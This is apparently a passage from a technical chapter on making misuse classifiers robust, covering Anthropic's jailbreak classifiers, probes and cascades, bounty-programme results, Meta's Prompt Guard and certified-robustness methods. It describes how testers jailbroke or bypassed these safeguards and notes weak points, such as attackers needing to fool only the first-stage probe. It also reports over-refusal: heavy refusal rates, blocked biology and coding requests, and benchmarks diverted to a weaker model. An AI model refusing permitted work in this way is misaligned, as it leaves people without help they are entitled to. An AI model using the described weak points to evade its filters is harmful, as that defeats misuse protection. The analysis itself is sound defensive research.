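This training lowers the average loss over whatever variants the programs produce, rather than the worst-case loss that the min-max objective targets. Suppose 999 variants of a harmful request each have a loss of 0.01, and one has a loss of 5. The worst-case loss is 5, but the average is only 0.015. Training on the average gives little weight to the one variant the classifier misses, even though an attacker needs only that variant to get past it.

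Producing more kinds of variant makes such gaps rarer. In tests at a fixed false positive rate, the classifiers generally caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues used more training data, more kinds of transformation or a larger model.

### The first loss and the first human test

In the first version, one classifier checks the request. Another checks Claude's answer while Claude is writing it, and can stop the answer at any token. The loss for the second classifier is:

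$$\lambda\, L_{\text{next}} \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(y,\, p_t)$$

The label $y$ applies to the whole answer of $T$ tokens, $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm after $t$ tokens, and $L$ is cross-entropy. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which guards against overfitting. Early in training, $p_t$ depends only on the classifier's score at position $t$. By three quarters of the way through training, it has become the highest probability at any position up to $t$, because the filter can't reverse a decision to stop. This maximum is over positions in an existing text, not over ways of altering the text.

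To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make Claude answer all ten forbidden questions in a set. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242–7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a report. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that made Claude answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

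But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. As with Redwood's injury filter, much of its robustness probably came from a very strict threshold.

Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, with smaller classifiers, many more examples of permitted content and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of attacks of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for Claude alone. On 5,000 sampled conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This version covered only chemical weapons. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% with a constitution for all four kinds of weapon. The human testers had not attacked either improved version, so the best evidence of robustness and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

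### Reading Claude's own activity

Later testing found 13 serious weaknesses in a system of the first kind, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the design. A single classifier now reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This classifier is larger than the old answer classifier, so the safeguards needed 50% more compute. Much of the rest of the project went into reducing that compute, mainly with linear probes.

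While Claude reads and writes, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes these numbers as its features, where the spam filters of 2004 took word counts:

$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of numbers from all layers at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and the constant the probe learns. A score $z_t$ of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, 4 means about 98%, and −4 means about 2%. Claude computes $h_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the operations per token of a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

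The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless words, and then only one turns harmful. At every token of the shared opening, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the probe towards "harmful" for one exchange and "harmless" for the other. The probe's predicted probability of harm therefore settles near 50% even though the opening is harmless.

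### Averaging the scores and weighting the loss

The first change is to average the scores over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4. Without averaging, that one token would have given a probability of 99.97% and stopped the answer. Averaging therefore makes the probe react only to a run of suspicious tokens. Once the probe is in use, it switches to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only a single number.

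The second change is to weight the loss at each token by a softmax of the averaged scores, a standard formula that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\sum_{t} q_t\, L(y,\, \bar{z}_t), \qquad q_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. With a very high temperature all tokens count equally, and with a very low one only the highest-scoring token counts.

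This example compares two four-token exchanges, with scores that are already averaged. Both start with two harmless tokens that score −4. The first exchange then turns harmful, and its scores rise to 0 and 4. The second stays harmless, but the probe wrongly gives its third token a high score.

| Token | Harmful exchange: score | Weight | Loss | Harmless exchange: score | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
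| 1 | −4 | 0.0003 | 4.02 | −4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.0003 | 4.02 | −4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.69 | 4 | 0.999 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.981 | 0.02 | −4 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| **Weighted loss** | | | **0.03** | | | **4.01** |
| **Loss with equal weights** | | | **2.19** | | | **1.02** |

With equal weights, the harmful exchange has the higher loss, although the probe handled it correctly. Nearly all of that loss comes from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. The softmax gives the opening almost no weight, so the loss drops to 0.03. In the harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, so the loss rises from 1.02 to 4.01. This weighting suits a filter that stops an answer at the first alarm, because one false alarm cuts off the answer even if the other three scores are correct.

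The probe would still have a high loss if it scored everything as harmless. If all four tokens of the harmful exchange scored −4, each would get a weight of 0.25, and the loss would be 4.02.

The sign of the score matters too. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of their scores would make the two opening tokens count as much as the last one, and the loss on the harmful exchange would be 2.67, even higher than with equal weights.

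At a low temperature, this loss depends mostly on the token with the highest score. In a harmless exchange, that token also has the highest loss, so the classifier is trained on the worst case. In a harmful exchange, that token has the lowest loss, which suits the task because one correct alarm is enough to stop the answer. The softmax loss is computed only on the text in the training set, whereas an inner maximisation would search for a rewrite of the harmful exchange that gives even its most suspicious token a low score.

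### The probe with each part removed

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not used in training. They set every classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which makes the comparison fairer than most in the malware studies.

Attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither averaging nor softmax weighting. Adding either one helped, and using both gave the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%. The combination also beat the first paper's loss, which was based on the highest probability so far. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Reading all of Claude's layers worked better than reading only some.

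The full probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, and better than a classifier about a third of that size. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Training it on more than a quarter of the available data didn't improve it, perhaps because a linear classifier is too simple to use the rest.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's less than those of the other separate classifier did, so the probe could catch some of what the Haiku classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the best weighting for each pair, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier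 equally did nearly as well.

All these results come from a fixed set of attacks aimed at other systems. They show that the new loss makes a better classifier, but not how well the probe would resist someone attacking it directly.

### The cascade

The final system has two stages. The probe scores every exchange, and when its score passes a low threshold, the system also runs the Haiku classifier. The final score is:

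$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Because an alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, its threshold can be far lower than that of a filter that refuses requests outright. In a month of live traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. However, the second stage never checks exchanges that the probe passes, so an attacker only has to fool the probe.

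An earlier cascade used a separate small classifier for its first stage. That classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to read everything, and replacing it with the probe removed most of that compute.

People attacked each system in the same kind of bounty programme, now with eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Costs are relative to the first design.

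| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute, which fell by a factor of more than 40 between the second system and the last. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in the last system in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, they would have found about 3.7, and if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. At the earlier cascade's rate, the expected number would be 1.7, so finding one is no sign that the last system is stronger. The rates are also hard to compare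 because the systems protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions partway through.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, testers found one weakness in the last system, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions. No one found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade during the bounty programme either, but experts working outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

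### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the first paper, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unprotected model, measured on a sample of conversations with filters for chemical weapons only. The 0.05% is the share of all live traffic that the system would have refused, from a test in which it scored exchanges without blocking them. Their own version of the first design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the reduction on a comparable basis is about a third. The two systems between the first design and the last had even lower refusal rates than the last.

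Even so, 0.05% is far lower than the false positive rate of any malware detector or injury filter covered so far. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would be refused about once every 100 days. Most refusals may still be mistakes. At this rate, a million requests would lead to 500 refusals, and if 10 of the million requests were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms.

An average false-positive rate that most users never notice could still make the system useless to a toxicologist, because false positives are more common in some subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and the probe had the same tendency with science in general.

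### An energy penalty on harmless prompts

Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small open model from 2025 that detects attempts to override an AI system's instructions, has a different change to the loss with a similar aim. Its training adds a penalty on harmless prompts to the usual cross-entropy. The penalty depends on the energy, a number computed from the raw class scores $z_k$:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

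The energy is strongly negative when any class score is large. Suppose one version of the guard gives a harmless prompt a score of 9 for "harmless" and 1 for "attack", while another gives it 4 and −4. The gap is 8 in both cases, so both versions give a 0.03% probability of an attack and have the same cross-entropy. But their energies are about −9 and −4, and Meta's penalty applies to large negative energies, so training favours the second version. The penalty is meant to stop the guard from fitting the harmless training prompts too closely, which should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar ones.

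Anthropic's loss barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening arbitrarily low, whereas Meta's energy penalty discourages extreme scores on harmless text. Both methods aim to reduce false alarms, and neither involves searching for attacks. Meta's penalty resembles the penalty on large logits that Mosbach and colleagues tested on images, which seemed to help until they used stronger attacks. The energy penalty may well make a guard more accurate on new prompts, but that is no reason to expect the guard to withstand an attacker who adapts.

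### Claude Fable 5

During 2026, Anthropic's filters became much more intrusive because misuse of its models had become more dangerous. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to flag many requests it considered probably harmless, and called this a safety margin.

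The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports the company's launch figure of safeguards triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of sessions would include at least one alarm. That per-request rate would still be five times the earlier 0.05%.

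Some users fared much worse than the average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

On 12 June, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate at over 99% against the technique in Amazon's report. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate.

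The 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic already knew and had trained the classifier to block, so it is closer to Shaham and colleagues' test on stored digits than to a test with new attacks. The benefit may also have been small, since what the classifier protected against was already widely available. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Nobody has published how much the classifier hindered programmers.

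### Redrawing the boundary

For biology users, by contrast, the filtering became less strict. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask about laboratory results or symptoms, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

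Anthropic credits this improvement to new rules and data, and doesn't mention a new training loss. It checked that the classifier still generally flagged dangerous requests, but published no false negative rate from before or after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from the classifier getting better at separating dangerous requests from harmless ones, and how much came from a more lenient boundary.

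The same question arises for cybersecurity. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next model, Anthropic promises about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Elsewhere in the text, it describes this as 60% fewer false positives. The two measures differ because part of the drop in interventions comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filters had blocked. Some requests that used to count as correct alarms are therefore now permitted, which reduces interventions without any classifier becoming more accurate.

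### More layers and a pause

In October, Anthropic described another layer that uses no separate classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for safety right after responding. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests, but it is easier to accept here because each assessment includes a priority score for human review. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes.

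Anthropic also has an automated system for finding jailbreaks, described in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company compared it with the bounty programmes it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was to match or exceed what all the bounty participants could find together, and Anthropic marked that goal as complete in October. A system that good could supply the inner attacker that the training has lacked, if Anthropic ran it against the current classifier in every round. So far, the company has presented it as a way of testing.

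In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the same essay, he announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes that delay as a way to improve security and alignment.

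The quoted explanation does not make clear whether the classifiers missed too many dangerous requests or could catch enough of them only by flagging too many harmless ones. As a model becomes more capable, each miss does more harm, so the threshold has to be lowered and more users are diverted. Eventually, releasing the model is worthwhile only with a better classifier.

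## Training for a proven guarantee

If an attack fails to fool a classifier, a more thorough search may still find an input that does. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with handwritten digits in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a seemingly robust network with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still gave the correct label, 8, to the worst image that PGD found. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set found an image that the network labelled 2. The robust accuracies given so far, including those of malware detectors and guard models, may be too high for the same reason.

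Certified training replaces the search with a calculation that can never come out below the true worst case. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes adversarial and certified training as working on opposite sides of the worst-case loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{cert}}(\theta, x, y)$$

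Adversarial training reduces the left-hand loss, while certified training reduces the right-hand loss. With two labels, a right-hand loss below 0.69 (the loss at a margin of zero) proves that no change in $S$ can flip the label. A loose bound can only understate the classifier's robustness.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest such calculation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest values each number inside the network could take. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.3, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The neuron computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ and replaces a negative result with zero. On the original input, its output $h$ is 0.4. The attacker can move the sum by at most 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5 in either direction, so the sum lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and $h$ lies between 0 and 0.9.

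For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the program keeps the centre $c$ and half-width $r$ of each interval:

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

This is the worst-case formula for a linear classifier, applied one layer at a time. At the end, the program has a range for the score of each class. It builds a set of worst-case scores $\hat{z}$ by taking the lowest value for the true class and the highest for every other class. Gowal and colleagues' loss combines these with the ordinary scores $z$:

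$$\kappa\, L(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, L(\hat{z}, y)$$

Suppose the score for "dangerous" in the example is $1.5 - 2h$. It is 0.7 on the original input but could fall to −0.3, so IBP cannot certify the label. The losses at these two scores are 0.40 and 0.85, and with $\kappa = 0.5$ the total is 0.63. To keep training stable, Gowal and colleagues start with ordinary training ($\kappa = 1$ and a budget of zero), then gradually lower $\kappa$ to 0.5 and raise the budget.

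The bound is exact in this example, but intervals ignore how neurons' outputs depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron's output $k$ always equals $h$, and the score is $1.5 - 2h + k$. The score then equals $1.5 - h$, which never falls below 0.6. IBP treats $h$ and $k$ as independent, so it combines $h = 0.9$ with $k = 0$, again gets −0.3, and fails to certify an input that no attacker could flip.

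Such errors build up from layer to layer, and on an ordinary network the bounds are often too loose to be useful. Training on the bound changes the network until the bound is fairly tight. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.6% of test images, and a much slower solver raised this only to 32.0%. IBP adds only about two forward passes to each training step. On a small digit network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with PGD training.

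Training for a proven guarantee lowers accuracy. The table shows Gowal and colleagues' results on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with a budget of only 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 0.0% | none proved |
| PGD | 48.5% | 30.0% | none proved |
| IBP | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The PGD-trained network did better even under attack. The IBP network's only advantage is the proof, which covers one image in sixteen.

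Newer methods mix the upper bound with the PGD loss during training, then use a separate program for the proof. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods, old and new, across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The newer methods were clearly better at small perturbation budgets, but all four gave broadly similar results at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the field had made only marginal progress since the first IBP networks. The best adversarially trained network has 73.71% accuracy under attack at that budget, more than twice the certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reached.

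Published figures are also too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned them on separate images, every method did worse.

### Randomised smoothing

IBP has to follow every calculation inside the network, while randomised smoothing only needs the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, train with the ordinary loss on images with random noise added:

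$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta, x_i + \eta, y_i)$$

To classify a new image, the program makes many noisy copies, runs the network on each, and returns the label with the most votes. Training with noise gave almost no protection in the experiments described earlier, but those networks classified each image only once. With a vote, a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so most of the votes stay the same.

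If the top label gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$, no change shorter than $R$ can alter the result:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it gives 1.645 and −1.645, so $R$ is 0.25 × 3.29, or about 0.82. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. An attacker limited to a length of 0.82 could change a single colour value by 82% of its range, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by just under 4 steps out of 255 each.

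Among all classifiers that give the top label to 95% of the noisy copies, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. A move of length $d$ reduces its share of votes for that label to $\Phi(1.645 - d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the share is 74% after a move of 0.5 and 50% after a move of 0.82. Any other classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least as much of it after the same move, so the theorem holds for a network of any size or design.

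Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the program estimates them from samples, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Proving a large radius takes many samples. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous votes prove a radius of about 0.75, while 100,000 unanimous votes prove about 1.9. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds per photograph. They certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, which needs stronger noise, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

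Classifying without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the program abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also push an input towards a tie to force an abstention. Whenever the program abstains, a safety filter would have to either flag the input, which adds false positives, or let it through.

### PDF malware with proved resistance

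Chen and colleagues applied certified training to malicious PDFs. They described each file by 3,514 zeros and ones, which record the objects in its internal tree. The tree has up to 42 main branches, and the perturbation set again limits how many of them an attacker may alter. Inserting material under the branch for pages alone can switch on any combination of 1,195 features. A refined form of interval analysis bounds the loss over all allowed changes, and training minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and this bound.

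The table shows the share of about 3,400 malicious test files that each detector provably catches, whatever the attacker does within the stated limit.

| Detector | False positive rate | Delete in one branch | Insert in one branch | Delete in two branches | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, one-branch edits | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
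| Certified training, one-branch edits | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Certified training, also inserting anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |

Against the one-branch gradient attack described earlier, the adversarially trained network caught 84.6% of files, but its certified accuracy against such insertions is 0%. Its worst-case accuracy is unknown but lies between these two figures. The network with certified training caught 99.97% of files under the same attack and has a certified accuracy of 91.9%, so its worst case falls in a much narrower range.

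The monotonic detector gets its guarantee from its design, which uses decision trees built so that adding a feature can never make a file look more harmless. The guarantee is strong against insertions but very weak against deletions.

Certified training raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%, or from about 700 to 5,600 false alarms per million harmless files. The higher rate is still far lower than those Evans reported for retrained PDF detectors, but it is high for a scanner. A guarantee against inserting anything anywhere raised the rate to 1.89%.

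Attacks that went beyond the edits covered by the guarantee could still evade detection. A program that altered real PDFs at random and kept the promising versions eventually evaded the network certified for one-branch edits on every file it tried. It needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. A simpler attack hid malicious code inside a harmless PDF. The guarantee does not cover this attack because the original file was not malware. The network certified for one-branch edits caught none of the 250 files made this way, and the one also certified against insertions anywhere caught 50.8%.

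### Regions inside a guard model

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for formal guarantees for guard models. They trained three guards in the usual way, without changing the training loss, from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tried to prove that each guard would flag everything in a region of harmful content.

That region is not a set of texts. A guard turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its last hidden state, and a final linear step turns this list into a probability of harm. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic prompts from a public dataset through each guard and drew a box around the resulting points. Finding the lowest score in the box takes a single interval calculation:

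$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \left(w_i c_i - |w_i|\, r_i\right)$$

Here, as in IBP, $c_i$ and $r_i$ are the centre and half-width of the box for number $i$. The weight of that number is $w_i$, and $b$ is a constant. If the probability at $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

All three guards failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues call the failures "safety holes", which makes the result sound stronger than it is. Some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A box that contains a missed prompt must fail, so running the guards on those prompts would have been enough to show that the single box fails. Even a successful proof would have covered little for the largest guard, because its single box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for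 testing.

The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the guard's threshold. The table compares this with the share of 100 toxic test prompts that the guard caught at the same threshold.

| Guard | Share of fitted distribution flagged | Test prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% |
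| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The large differences for Llama and BERT suggest that the fitted distributions describe the prompts poorly. The calculation also assumes that harmful prompts arrive at random, but an attacker chooses the ones that get through. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure from 55% to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts instead of 6.

### Do certificates amount to security?

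Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that the label stays the same near the input the classifier received, but not that the label is right or that nobody has already altered the input. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified on every input.

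Certified accuracy counts only correct labels on a labelled test set, so a classifier that gives every input the same label scores badly on a set with both harmful and harmless inputs. Chen and colleagues measured theirs on malware alone, so their false positive rates are essential. A certificate on a received input also guarantees that, if an attacker moved the input by less than the certified radius, the classifier would have given the original the same label. An attack that changes the label of a certified input must therefore have moved it further than that radius.

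The dispute is then about whether real attackers stay within the limit. Cullen and colleagues point out that a guarantee under one measure of change may not hold under another. Moving every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by the usual 8 steps gives a change of length 1.74, more than twice the radius of 0.82 in the example above. Rotating an image can produce a far larger change. Cullen and colleagues also warn that seeing the certificates helps attackers learn where not to search, so only trusted users should have access to them.

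A certificate can also depend on an assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, a defence that alters random characters in copies of a chatbot's prompt and combines the answers. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. In tests, success rates fell gradually, so the paper replaces the certificate with a probabilistic one fitted to observed attacks. The new certificate is more realistic, but it might not hold for attacks that behave differently from those observed.

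Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection can still help. Their worry is that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences.

### Certificates for edited text

One response is to certify changes that attackers actually make. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) does this for text by deleting random tokens, whereas Cohen and colleagues add noise. Suppose the program deletes each token with probability 0.9, and 95% of the shortened copies of a spam email get the label "spam". If the spammer inserts one token, 90% of the copies lose it and look just like copies of the original, so at least 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, of the votes must still be for "spam". After six insertions the minimum is 50.5%, still a majority, but after seven it is 45.4%.

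Similar reasoning covers deleted and replaced tokens. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the tokens in longer texts, which can lose more words before their label becomes unclear. This complicates the proof because an edit that changes the length also changes the deletion rate. On four tasks, including spam detection, AdaptDel raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier methods and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points.

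Huang and colleagues also report that the typical number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 200 tokens, each further edit multiplies that number by roughly ten million, so the increase amounts to only four or five more edits.

### Cheaper certificates

Smoothing needs thousands of runs of the classifier for each certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce this to one run. They set a confidence threshold using full certificates for a few hundred ordinary inputs. They then add noise to each new input once and certify it if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold. Choosing the label still takes 50 runs, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51.

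On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. On news articles sorted by topic, it fell from 84.7% to 66.3% against one inserted token, and from 60.3% to 23.5% against three.

The guarantee also becomes weaker. It limits the average rate at which the program certifies an input whose label an attack has changed, and the researchers set this limit at 5% of all inputs. Such a limit is poorly suited to rare dangers. If 10 of a million requests are dangerous, it allows 50,000 wrong certificates, which could include all 10 dangerous requests. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed the limit in rare classes, and they recommend the method where some errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets.

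### What a guarantee over embeddings covers

Certificates for edits do not help much against paraphrase, because a person who rewords a whole message makes far more than six edits. They can also cover edits that change a text's true label, as inserting the word "not" may do. Huang and colleagues accept that the number of edits is only a proxy for change in meaning.

A guarantee over embeddings covers every small change to the numbers that represent the words, including changes that match no real text. It covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding is close enough. Suppose the certified radius for a whole text is 0.82 and each synonym lies 0.3 from the word it replaces. Seven replacements move the text by 0.3 × √7, or 0.79, which is within the radius, but eight move it by 0.85. The guarantee does not cover replacing "harmed" with "helped", which were 0.92 apart in the earlier example.

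Rewording usually also changes the number of words. Inserting one word at the start moves every later word to the next position, so nearly all the embeddings change. Huang and colleagues therefore note that certificates over embeddings typically do not cover insertions and deletions of any size.

Kezins and colleagues avoid this difficulty because a guard turns a text of any length into one list of numbers. A proof for their region would mean that the guard flags every text whose list falls inside it. The proof leaves out the rest of the network, which determines whether a particular rewording falls inside. An attacker would only need a harmful wording whose list falls outside the region.
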